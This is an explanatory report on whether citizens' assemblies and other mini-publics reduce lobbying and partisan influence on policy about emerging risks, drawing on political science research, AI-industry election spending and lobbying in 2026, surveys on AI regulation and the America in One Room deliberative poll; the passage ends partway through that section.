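# Does public deliberation reduce the influence of vested interests and polarisation on policy about emerging risks?

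## What are vested interests, polarisation and public deliberation?

Public deliberation is discussion in which members of the public hear evidence and arguments, weigh them together and give a judgement. Its main modern form is the mini-public, a forum of people chosen by lot to resemble the population. Public authorities have used mini-publics to get advice on abortion law, hospital sites, climate policy and gene technology. *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, by DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes the method, reports 733 such processes between 1986 and October 2023, based on a database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

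For policy on new technology, supporters claim specifically that a randomly chosen group of citizens, once informed, will judge the technology with less distortion from money and party than elected politicians or ordinary public opinion do. Goodin and Dryzek (2006), in *Deliberative Impacts*, quote an early version of this idea from the political scientist Robert Dahl, who proposed a "minipopulus" of perhaps a thousand citizens who would spend about a year on one issue. Its verdict would stand for what the whole public would decide if everyone could use the best available knowledge. For the supporters' claim to hold, a mini-public only has to be freer of outside influence than a parliament or an opinion poll on the same question.

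Vested interests are organised parties that stand to gain or lose materially from a policy and act to shape it. They include companies that sell a technology, unions whose members it would replace, and advocacy groups whose income depends on public alarm. These parties often know things that legislators need to know, so their involvement is not in itself a distortion. It is harmful when it amounts to capture, which Junius (2025), in *What about elite manipulation in deliberative mini-publics?*, defines as powerful factions intentionally influencing public policy to the detriment of the general public. Intent and detriment are both hard to prove, and Junius warns against inferring capture from a list of who gained, because policies often have consequences that nobody planned.

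Polarisation can mean issue polarisation, the distance between the policy positions of opposing parties' supporters, or affective polarisation, the dislike those supporters feel for each other. People can detest the other side and still agree with it about a policy, such as the licensing of a new drug, and a forum might reduce the dislike without changing anyone's view of the policy. Party loyalty also shapes opinion through party cues, which are signals of where one's party stands. People may follow these cues without weighing the policy, and with a new technology they can receive a cue before they hear any argument.

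### Why emerging risks are open to distortion

An emerging risk is a possible harm that comes from a new technology or a new use of an old one, and whose likelihood and size nobody can yet estimate with confidence. Examples include the possible harms from genetically modified crops in the 1990s and from advanced AI today.

Uncertainty about emerging risks makes it easier for vested interests to influence policy. When there is a long record of accidents, people can soon tell if a company is understating a danger or a campaign group is exaggerating one. Without that record, hopeful and frightening forecasts can both seem reasonable, and the side with more money can repeat its own more often. Legislators who look for advice are also likely to get it from someone with a stake in the answer, because many of the people who understand a new technology best work for the firms that build it or depend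 on those firms for data and funding.

Most members of the public have no settled opinion for politicians to follow. *Citizens' assemblies*, Elstub and Khoban's review of critiques of the method, traces this worry through several classic works of political science. Philip Converse argued in 1964 that much of what surveys record is "non-attitudes", answers that fluctuate because people know little about the subject. John Zaller concluded in 1992 that political elites can induce public opinion. Anthony Downs considered the public's ignorance rational, since one voter has almost no chance of changing a policy and so has little reason to study it.

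Converse and Zaller took these findings as grounds for leaving policy to competing elites. Advocates of mini-publics accept much of the diagnosis but propose giving a small group time, information and a reason to believe that its conclusion will count. This could work well for a new technology, because people without a fixed view have less to unlearn. However, the first persuasive speaker can also win them over more easily, which may give influence to whoever decides the speaking order.

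### How a mini-public works

The process starts with a commissioning body, usually a government, parliament or city council, which sets the remit, meaning the question the forum must answer and the limits on its answer. DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly* advises this body to ask a neutral question in plain language and to promise publicly, in advance, to respond to the recommendations. The wording matters because a forum asked how a country should regulate a technology will struggle to say that the country should not have it. The commissioning body then normally hands the work to an independent operator, so that officials with a preferred answer do not run the sessions.

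The operator recruits members through a two-stage lottery, known as sortition. It sends invitations to a large random sample, often 10,000 to 30,000 people, and then draws the members from those who accept, adjusting the draw so that the group matches the population on gender, age, location and some measure of education or income. Some operators also match on attitudes to the topic, which is useful where opinion is already divided. However, the members come only from people willing to take part, and Goodin and Dryzek point out that many of those invited decline.

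A content group of specialists with differing views then prepares an information kit, which DemocracyNext suggests should be 50 to 200 pages long, and draws up a list of expert witnesses and advocates. Each witness gets equal time, and members can ask for more witnesses if they think a viewpoint is missing. Small-group discussions stay private, partly to keep lobbyists and activists away from the members. DemocracyNext's *During the Assembly* says organisers should also tell members what to do if a lobbyist approaches them and which contacts to report.

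In the sessions, members question the witnesses and then talk in small groups. A facilitator makes sure that everyone speaks and that the group addresses the trade-offs, but does not argue for an outcome. The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* recommends that members meet in person for at least four full days. In most types of forum, the members then draft recommendations over several rounds. DemocracyNext encourages operators to let the commissioning body and relevant stakeholders comment on the clarity of the drafts. This should catch misunderstandings, but it also gives an interested party a chance to press for softer wording, although the members have the final say.

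Members vote on which recommendations go into the report. DemocracyNext requires 75 to 80 per cent support, while Česnulaitytė, in *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a survey of OECD cases up to 2020, describes a simple majority as the most common rule for citizens' assemblies. Members hand the report to the commissioning body, which responds officially. In some places the law or a parliamentary resolution requires a response. Neither Ireland nor Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of Belgium, obliges politicians to agree with the recommendations, but both require them to respond. According to *Blueprints for Democratic Wellbeing* (Escobar and Elstub, 2026), the Irish government must reply formally within six months, while politicians in Ostbelgien must explain why they will not carry out a recommendation, and a joint committee there reviews progress a year later.

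### Types of forum, and what they are not

Four types of mini-public appear repeatedly in the evidence on technology policy. The averages below come from Česnulaitytė, and those for citizens' assemblies are based on only six cases.

| Type | Average members | Average days of meetings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 | Detailed joint recommendations |
| Citizens' jury or panel | 34 | 4.1 | Joint recommendations |
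| Consensus conference | 16 | 4.0 | Joint recommendations, usually by consensus |
| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 | Survey answers before and after |

A citizens' assembly considers a broad question over many weekends. The first, in British Columbia in 2004, proposed a new electoral system for the province. A citizens' jury does similar work on a smaller scale, usually on a narrower question such as where to put a hospital. The Danish Board of Technology developed the consensus conference in 1987 for discussing new technologies. A small lay panel works out its own questions in preparatory meetings, puts them to experts in public, and then tries to agree on a report that it writes itself.

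Unlike all of these, the deliberative poll, which James Fishkin devised in 1988, produces no joint text, so there is no draft for anyone to water down. Members answer a confidential survey, hear and question experts, talk in small groups, and answer the survey again. The paired surveys make the method well suited to measuring changes of opinion. Its weakness is that members react to options someone else has written.

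The name of a deliberative process does not reliably indicate its design. For example, Česnulaitytė reclassified five British and Canadian "citizens' assemblies" as juries or panels because their design was closer to that type.

Mini-publics differ from open consultation, in which anyone may attend a meeting or send in a comment. Open consultation attracts people who feel strongly and organisations with staff to write submissions. Britain's 2003 debate on genetically modified food, "GM Nation?", combined open meetings with groups that came close to being mini-publics. Goodin and Dryzek count some 675 open meetings, whose participants selected themselves, and ten of these "Narrow but Deep" groups, which the organisers convened partly to check whether the open meetings gave a fair picture.

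The OECD's *Guidelines for Citizen Participation Processes* define a stakeholder as any interested or affected party, including companies, campaign groups, universities and public bodies. When stakeholders bargain over a rule, each representative defends a position and looks for a deal that the others can accept. People without an organisation to represent them are left out. As Goodin and Dryzek acknowledge, the result should reach policy more easily because the powerful players helped to make it. A mini-public gives up this advantage, since the interested parties serve only as witnesses and remain free to fight the outcome afterwards.

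### Why a lottery might protect against pressure

Junius collects the theoretical reasons for expecting mini-publics to resist capture better than parliaments do. Elected politicians often need money for campaigns, and donors can expect something in return, whereas people chosen by lot have no campaign to fund. Politicians and civil servants also have long careers, which a powerful industry can help or harm, while members of a mini-public serve for only a few days or months. Equal status should help as well, because a forum of a hundred equals has no minister or party leader whose support would be especially valuable to a lobbyist.

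These arguments about incentives also apply to party pressure, since no party whip can threaten a member's reselection. Critics draw the opposite conclusion, arguing that people who serve briefly and never face re-election have little reason to resist improper attempts to influence them.

### Three links and a test of influence

Even if the incentives work as advocates expect, the claim about money and party depends on three links, all of which must hold.

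To reduce the influence of vested interests and polarisation, deliberation must lead members of the forum to rely more on evidence and less on party cues or advertising. Whether their opinions change does not show whether this has happened. A one-sided briefing can change a whole group's opinions, and a member whose opinion stays the same may now hold it for better reasons. Researchers can measure narrower things, such as whether the views of opposing parties' supporters become more alike.

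The forum must also stay independent of the commissioning body and of organised interests. Elstub and Khoban cite several studies in which the information that members received had the greatest influence on their opinions. The more readily evidence changes members' minds, the more reason an interested party has to compromise the forum's independence by choosing the evidence.

Finally, the result must change policy. Most mini-publics only advise, so an industry that left the forum alone can still lobby the minister once the report is out. A match between the report and later law is weak evidence of influence, because the government may have already wanted that policy. Researchers need to compare what the government did with what it would have done had the forum never met. Goodin and Dryzek credit Danish consensus conferences in the late 1980s with influencing parliament's decision to limit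 the use of genetic screening in hiring and insurance, but they concede that a sceptic could say the policy might have been the same anyway.

Vrydagh (2022), in *Measuring the impact of consultative citizen participation*, offers a practical version of this counterfactual test. The researcher collects decision-makers' stated preferences from before the forum, compares them with each recommendation, and then checks whether the recommendation appears in the eventual policy. A recommendation that fits the earlier agenda can have at most a "continuous" influence, if it repeats what was there, or an "enriching" one, if it adds something small. Recommendations that depart from the agenda provide stronger evidence of influence. They may introduce a new idea ("innovating"), reverse the government's course ("shifting") or persuade it to drop a plan ("inhibiting").

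Vrydagh applied the test to a panel of 40 Brussels residents who met in 2017 to advise on a ten-year transport plan. The first version of the plan included 48 of the panel's 74 ideas, 32 of them in full. Of those 32, 25 matched what the governing coalition or the transport minister's party had already said it wanted in 2014, and seven were new. The government fully adopted 57 per cent of the ideas that matched its agenda and 23 per cent of the others, a pattern known as selective adoption, or cherry-picking. No idea reversed the government's course or led it to abandon a plan.

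Interviews with seven people involved in the follow-up suggested that the panel had less influence in some ways, and more in others, than the documents alone showed. Policymakers could not recall learning any new ideas from the panel, so even the seven "innovating" ones may have been familiar to the experts who drafted the plan. Some apparent cherry-picking had an ordinary explanation. For example, the panel wanted a road toll that only non-residents would pay, but a member of the minister's staff said this would breach European law. The panel also seems to have had an effect that comparing documents could not detect. The plan took a position against cars when motorists' supporters dominated the press coverage, and the policymakers said that the panel's agreement gave them the confidence to persist and helped persuade politicians that most residents supported them. The policymakers wanted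 the plan to pass, so their account calls for some caution, but if it is right, the panel helped the plan survive organised opposition even though it changed little of the text.

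## How do lobbying and party loyalty shape policy on new technologies?

A policy that would benefit most people can still fail if its opponents are few and each stands to lose a lot. The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Everyone affected by a policy shares in the result whether or not they helped to fight for it, so each person is tempted to leave the work to others. In a large group, one person's contribution makes no visible difference and nobody notices who didn't help, whereas a single member of a small group may have enough at stake to pay for the whole effort.

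Suppose a proposed safety rule for a new technology would cost ten firms $10 million each ($100 million in total) and be worth $40 to each of five million people ($200 million in total). The rule would have a net benefit of $100 million. Suppose also that a $2 million lobbying campaign would cut its chance of passing from 60 to 30 per cent. The campaign would save each firm an expected $3 million (30 per cent of $10 million), so any one of them would gain by paying for it alone.

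The same campaign costs each citizen an expected $12, or $60 million in total. Citizens could match the firm's budget if each gave 40 cents, but nobody has a selfish reason to give it, because one missing contribution makes no difference. If one person in a hundred gave $10, the organisers would have $500,000, a quarter of what the firm can spend, before paying to reach anyone.

Olson's logic is too pessimistic if taken literally, since governments have passed many consumer and environmental laws over the objections of concentrated industries. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), James Q. Wilson credited such laws to political entrepreneurs, who build a career or a cause on a widely shared interest, often after a scandal or an accident. With an emerging risk, the accident may not have happened yet. A rich donor can also cover the wider public's organising costs, as has happened with AI.

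### How interests turn resources into influence

Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, supplying research, draft text and political intelligence that a small staff cannot produce. Lobbying can therefore shape policy without changing anyone's mind, because legislators with many goals make more progress on the ones that come with free labour. This help matters more when the subject is technical and there are many proposals. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the investigations arm of the Washington watchdog POGO, cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress, about half of them aimed at reducing harms.

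The evidence that campaign donations buy votes in a legislature is weaker than many people assume. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder (2003), in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, reviewed nearly 40 studies of donations and congressional votes. In about three-quarters of the cases, donations had no statistically significant effect or the opposite of the expected effect. There is stronger evidence that donations buy access. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016) ran a field experiment in which a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices for meetings and told a random selection of them that the attendees were donors. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew they would be meeting donors. Lobbyists use meetings to give policymakers free research and draft text.

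Vested interests can also pay for research. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product", and Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced the same tactic through later disputes over acid rain and climate change in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 31 whose authors had links to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. Creating doubt was enough for the industry, because a government that is waiting for better evidence leaves the existing rules in place. For a new technology, this often means leaving it unregulated. An advocacy group that depends on public alarm has the opposite incentive, to fund work that makes a speculative harm look settled.

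Lobbying has less influence when the public is paying attention. Pepper Culpepper, in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), compared rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. The public rarely cared about these rules, parties mostly ignored them, and organised managers largely got the rules they wanted. Culpepper attributes their success to lobbying capacity and legislators' deference to their expertise, rather than to campaign donations. When an issue becomes prominent, politicians can win votes by opposing business, and expertise counts for less. If Culpepper is right, companies have the most influence over details the public rarely follows, such as definitions, thresholds and enforcement schedules, even when they are losing the public argument.

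### How far do interest groups outweigh citizens?

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) is the best-known attempt to measure who influences US policy. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking Americans whether they favoured a particular change in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among people at the middle of the income distribution, whom they called average citizens, and among people at the 90th percentile, whom they used as a stand-in for economic elites. They then recorded whether the government made the change within four years.

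They also coded where 43 powerful interest groups stood, including business associations, unions and mass-membership groups such as the retirees' organisation AARP. Their index of net interest-group alignment was

ln(F + ½f + 1) − ln(O + ½o + 1),

where F and f are the numbers of groups strongly and somewhat in favour, and O and o the numbers strongly and somewhat opposed. The logarithms mean that each extra ally counts for less. Four strong supporters facing no opposition give a score of 1.61, and eight give 2.20.

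Gilens and Page scaled each measure from 0 to 1 and estimated its relationship with policy change, first alone and then alongside the others.

| Whose preferences | Estimate alone | Estimate with all three together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Taken at face value, the estimates in the right-hand column imply that a policy is roughly 56 percentage points more likely to be adopted when interest groups support it most strongly than when they oppose it most strongly. The same shift in average citizens' opinion raises the chance by about three points. When Gilens and Page split the interest groups, they found a larger estimate for business groups (0.43) than for mass-based groups (0.24).

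Critics focused on Gilens and Page's comparison of the middle class and the affluent. The two groups' preferences correlate at 0.78, which makes it hard to separate their effects in a regression. Omar Bashir (2015) used simulated data to show that the method can miss real influence by average citizens. In *When Do the Rich Win?*, J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) re-examined the same 1,779 questions and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90 per cent of them. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle class 47 per cent, a gap too small to suggest oligarchy. Gilens and Page reply that frequent agreement does not show that average citizens have power. These citizens may get what they want only when richer people want it too, which Gilens and Page call "democracy by coincidence".

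Most of this dispute does not affect the estimate of interest groups' influence. The groups' positions were almost unrelated to average citizens' opinions (a correlation of 0.04), so this estimate suffers much less from the overlap that undermines the comparison between income groups, and it barely changes when the other measures are added to the model. However, it is still a correlation, and groups may join fights they expect to win. No survey covers the proposals they kept off the agenda, and the model explains only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes.

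*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009) followed 98 issues in Washington and found only a weak link between a side's resources and its success. Rich and poor organisations often worked on the same side, which partly evened out the sides' resources. The strongest predictor of success was defending existing policy, which tended to survive. Overall, it seems safe to conclude that organised groups have substantial influence on American policy, but the reanalyses do not support the claim that ordinary citizens have none.

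### How party cues change the way people weigh arguments

Party loyalty distorts policy in a different way. Using a party's position as a guide saves people time, and may be sensible if the party shares their values. It becomes a problem when they follow the party's position instead of weighing the arguments.

James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus (2013), in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, tested when that happens through survey experiments in the United States on offshore oil drilling and the DREAM Act, a bill to give legal status to some immigrants who had arrived as children. They had already tested which arguments people found strong and which weak. Each respondent in the main experiments read one argument in favour and one against, each either strong or weak.

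Respondents also received one of three versions of the party background. Some read nothing about the parties. Others read that Republicans tended to take one side and Democrats the other, but that the parties were not far apart and each had members on both sides. The rest read that the parties tended to take those same sides and were starkly divided. This made 12 combinations, plus a control group that read no arguments. Everyone rated their support on a seven-point scale.

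When respondents read nothing about the parties, or read that the parties were close together, both Republicans and Democrats found a strong argument more persuasive than a weak one. When they read that the parties were far apart, they moved towards their own party's position even if the argument for it was weak, and they were more confident in the resulting opinions. Each party took the same side in both descriptions, so respondents gave less weight to the arguments because they read that the parties were far apart, not just because they learned where their own party stood.

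These were brief surveys without discussion, on issues where the parties already had a history. *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (Bullock, 2011) found that party had a weaker effect when people had more information. Participants who received substantial detail about a policy usually responded to it at least as much as to the parties' positions. Party cues are therefore most powerful when politicians are visibly divided and citizens know little. Citizens know little about most new technologies, so the power of these cues depends largely on whether the parties have taken opposite sides yet.

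### AI companies' money in the 2026 elections

AI policy is a current test of both distortions. In August 2025, investors and executives from the AI industry launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. According to *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026), the network wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its biggest donors.

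Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, followed some months later. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the network $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that none of the money went to elections. Both networks have separate arms for Democrats and Republicans.

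Stan puts spending by all AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group that wants tighter campaign finance law, reports in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to such groups, including some that do not disclose their donors. This second figure measures donations to the groups, not the groups' spending on races.

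The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Alex Bores, a state legislator and former computer engineer, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million in support. Using federal election records, Sledge puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which is more than two-fifths of what the two networks spent on primaries.

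Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore removed an opponent without gaining an ally, and the side supporting Bores lost despite having nearly twice the money. In *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) reported Bores's warning during the campaign that the attack would deter other legislators from regulating AI.

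The donors also did badly in November. Leading the Future's affiliates put $4.8 million behind Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to Annie Andrews. Andrews had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), a race-by-race account by the writer who runs the tracker behind Stan's total, gives a figure nearer $4.1 million. Public First spent $960,000 promoting Rhett Marques in an Alabama primary, but he lost the general election. It was on the winning side in Colorado's 8th District, where it spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent. Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost.

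The election results do not show that the money had no effect. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress, and a national swing of that kind would have defeated many Republican candidates whoever paid for their advertising. The networks also barely contested the general election. Sledge found in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races, and most of Leading the Future's went to safe seats.

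Spending on a candidate who is certain to win does little to change the result, but it may buy goodwill. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) describes how the cryptocurrency industry used such spending to reward loyalty and inflate its win rate, and argues that much of the industry's leverage came from legislators' fear of its money. The midterm defeats should weaken that fear. Nobody can count the bills that fear had already prevented, because a legislator who decides not to introduce a bill leaves no record.

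Public First and Leading the Future spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, yet their television and digital ads largely avoided AI, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). The donors were trying to choose the people who would write the rules by using whatever issues moved voters, not to persuade anyone about the technology. Better public understanding of AI would not protect an election from that kind of influence.

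### Lobbying between elections

Lobbying continues after election spending stops in November. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to POGO's review of official disclosures. That was 23 per cent more than in the second quarter and 61 per cent more than a year earlier. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

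The growth comes mainly from the newer firms. According to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million in the first half of the year, and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million. Google (about $6.5 million) and Microsoft (about $5 million) spent roughly as much as in earlier years. These figures cover all of each company's federal lobbying, and many of the subjects that companies like Google or Meta lobby on have little to do with AI.

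The New York primary alone shows that some of the money supports regulation, although POGO quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, as saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". However, a split in the industry protects the public only on the questions that companies disagree about. Anthropic's and OpenAI's backers disagree about safety rules and state laws. Where every AI company wants the same thing, such as cheap electricity or protection from lawsuits, no company has a reason to fund the other side, and Olson's imbalance returns in full.

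The industry has also had mixed results on its main demand. The Senate stripped a provision overriding state AI laws from a bill before Leading the Future campaigned for a national framework (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). The industry can lose a visible vote in Congress, as Culpepper's theory would predict once an issue is prominent. In the states, companies have also lobbied over the details of laws already passed, including Colorado's AI Act.

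### Do voters divide by party over AI?

Republicans and Democrats are mostly not divided over the AI rules that researchers have asked them about. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 American adults in July and August 2025. Respondents read a short briefing on each proposal and rated arguments for and against it before giving a verdict. Experts from both sides had reviewed the material for accuracy and balance. The results below come from its report, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

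| Proposal | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government test before release for AI that makes life-affecting decisions | 79% | 84% | 81% |
| Government audits of such AI already in use | 78% | 82% | 78% |
| Disclosure of training data to the government on request | 74% | 77% | 76% |
| Ban on deepfakes in campaign advertising | 80% | 83% | 78% |
| Labels on all publicly shared deepfakes | 80% | 83% | 81% |
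| International treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | 74% | 75% | 77% |

The largest gap between the parties was five points, with Republicans more supportive. Between 59 and 69 per cent of respondents found arguments against testing and auditing convincing, including the argument that too much caution would hurt innovation, but 77 to 84 per cent found the arguments in favour convincing. Support for the pre-release test had hardly changed since 2024, when it was 81 per cent.

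More recent surveys by the same group point the same way. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in Colorado's Battleground District?* (2026) and its companion releases report surveys of more than 40,000 people, conducted nationally and in 39 competitive states and districts between February and August 2026. On each of the 14 topics, including AI, most of the questions drew majorities from both parties. But the researchers had chosen the questions because earlier surveys had found bipartisan support for them. The results are therefore good evidence that this agreement persists and holds where elections are close, but they can't be used to estimate what share of all possible AI policies would divide the parties.

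Both sets of surveys used opt-in online panels, with response rates of around 8 per cent. Respondents also had no reason to rank AI against other concerns, and a person can favour a safety test without letting it decide their vote. Votes on data centres make the agreement across parties more believable on at least that subject. In November 2026 voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state measures, by Stan's count, a result that would be unlikely if opposition came from only one party.

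The agreement may not last. The Maryland briefings set out arguments but not the parties' positions, so they measured opinion in something like the calm conditions of Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus's experiment. Politicians and campaigners have begun to show voters where the parties stand. The White House opposed regulation in its 2025 AI Action Plan. Curi reports that in the 2026 campaign the Democratic group Tomorrow Together ran advertisements in four states attacking Republicans' record on AI. In Kansas, a conservative AI group called Alliance for a Better Future paid for an advertisement that promoted AI and warned that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders, two of the best-known politicians on the left, would try to regulate it "for their benefit". White reports that the candidate it supported lost, but such advertisements still give Republicans a reason to dislike regulation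 that is unrelated to its merits.

For now, organised interests seem to distort American AI policy more than partisan division does. More than 80 per cent of both Republican and Democratic voters favour requiring tests of AI systems, so disagreement between them cannot explain why Congress has not done so. Lobbying is plausibly part of the reason, but party leaders' priorities and the many ways to block a bill in Congress probably matter too, and no study has separated their effects. A mini-public on whether to test AI systems could do little to bring the two parties' supporters together, because they already largely agree. It could do more on questions that this agreement leaves open, such as which systems need a test, who should run it and what happens to a company whose system fails.

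## Does deliberation reduce partisan disagreement?

Talking about politics can move people closer together or further apart, depending on who takes part and how the discussion is run. The best evidence on mini-publics comes from the United States, where Republicans and Democrats who deliberated for a weekend moved closer on most of the issues that divided them, but had largely moved back within a year.

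### Why discussion might drive people apart

In *The Law of Group Polarization*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1999) argued that people who lean the same way tend to finish a discussion with a more extreme version of the view they started with. Sunstein calls this group polarisation. It can also increase issue polarisation, because two groups with opposite leanings move further apart if each talks only among its own members.

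The finding goes back to experiments that James Stoner ran at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the early 1960s. Management students said how much risk someone should accept in 12 situations, such as leaving a secure job for a new company. They then discussed each case and agreed on an answer. Twelve of the 13 groups tended to choose riskier answers than their members had given alone. In their private views after the discussion, 39 per cent of the students had moved towards risk and 16 per cent towards caution. Later researchers found that groups became more cautious on some other problems, and that the direction of the shift depended on how members leaned at the start.

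One of Sunstein's two explanations is that like-minded people mostly hear arguments for the view they already hold. Suppose six people lean towards banning a technology, and each can think of three reasons for a ban and one against, with no two people thinking of the same reason. After the discussion, everyone has heard 18 reasons for a ban and six against. The ratio is still three to one, but the surplus of reasons for a ban has grown from two to 12, so each person has grounds for more confidence.

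Social comparison is the other explanation. People like to think of themselves as, say, slightly bolder than average. When they learn that everyone else is just as bold, they have to take a bolder position to stay above average. Telling people what others think, without any discussion, produces about half the shift towards risk that discussion does.

In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie tested the prediction in two Colorado cities. Groups from mostly liberal Boulder and groups from mostly conservative Colorado Springs discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative, so the division between the cities grew. Opinions within each group also became more alike, which could have looked like consensus to someone who watched only one group.

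### Why a mini-public might bring them together

In 1999, Sunstein noted that the groups in James Fishkin's deliberative polls did not systematically polarise. He credited the briefing materials, which contain arguments members might not have thought of themselves. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), Fishkin, Siu and colleagues add that random assignment puts supporters of both parties in the same small group. The confidential survey also gives members less reason to adjust their views to impress others.

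A different risk in mixed groups is that debate will leave both sides more entrenched, because psychologists have found that partisans often pick holes in opposing arguments while accepting friendly ones uncritically. On this point, Fishkin and colleagues rely on the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who found that people try harder to be accurate when they expect to justify their judgements to others or think those judgements will have consequences. Deliberative polls are designed to create both conditions.

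This explains why a mixed group might not polarise, but balanced arguments could also leave everyone's views unchanged. Fishkin and colleagues expect convergence because most partisans have heard only one side's case, so the other side's arguments are newer to them and more likely to change their minds.

The prediction about dislike is based instead on Gordon Allport's 1954 contact hypothesis. Contact between hostile groups should reduce prejudice if their members have equal status, common goals and institutional support, and cooperate. In a deliberative poll, a small group of Republicans and Democrats has to agree on questions for the experts, a shared task that neither party can win.

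### America in One Room

Fishkin and colleagues tested these ideas in Dallas from 19 to 22 September 2019, in a deliberative poll called America in One Room. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited registered voters from its nationally representative survey panel. Of the 526 who came, 523 completed the weekend. NORC also recruited a control group of 844, who answered the same questions at about the same times but received no briefing and did not take part in the discussions.

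The agenda covered immigration, the economy and taxes, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Experts with opposing views and a nonpartisan advisory committee checked the briefing materials, which did not link proposals to parties or candidates. Leaving out those links removed one source of party cues, although most participants must have known where the parties stood on a subject like the Affordable Care Act. Participants stayed in the same group of about 13 all weekend, alternating between discussions and sessions in which experts answered the groups' questions, each lasting 90 minutes.

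Participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) before and after the weekend. Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of these as extremely polarised. To qualify, a proposal had to be rated 0 by at least 15 per cent of one party's supporters and 10 by at least 15 per cent of the other's. Among supporters who took a position, most of the first party also had to oppose it and most of the second had to favour it.

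The parties' average scores moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals. Fishkin and colleagues count 19 of these changes as significant, or 20 when they compare the participants with the control group. Both counts include the proposal to rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership trade agreement, on which the gap did not narrow significantly but Republicans moved from opposition to support.

The amount of convergence varied by subject. Averaging the party gaps that Fishkin and colleagues published for each proposal gives these figures, in points on the 0-to-10 scale:

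| Issue | Polarised proposals | Average gap before | Average gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 5 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Economy and taxes | 7 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Health care | 5 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Foreign policy | 3 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Environment | 6 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| All | 26 | 3.9 | 3.0 |

The average partisan gap shrank by a little under a quarter, which is a lot for one weekend, but most of the disagreement remained. The gap changed least on the environment, the subject closest to the regulation of risky technology. On a Green New Deal, a plan for large public investments in infrastructure and renewable energy, the gap grew from 4.6 to 5.0 points.

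The civic studies scholar Peter Levine points out in *the "America in One Room" experiment* that some of the largest shifts were among people who had backed their own side's boldest ideas. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to come back legally fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Democratic support for a "baby bond", a government fund for every newborn child, fell from 62 to 21 per cent. Some Democrats worried about the cost of such programmes, given the national debt.

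However, the two parties rarely moved toward each other. On four of the five immigration proposals, Democrats moved further in the direction they already leaned, and the gap narrowed only because Republicans shifted more in that same direction. On the baby bond, Republicans became even more opposed, but the gap still narrowed because Democratic support fell by more.

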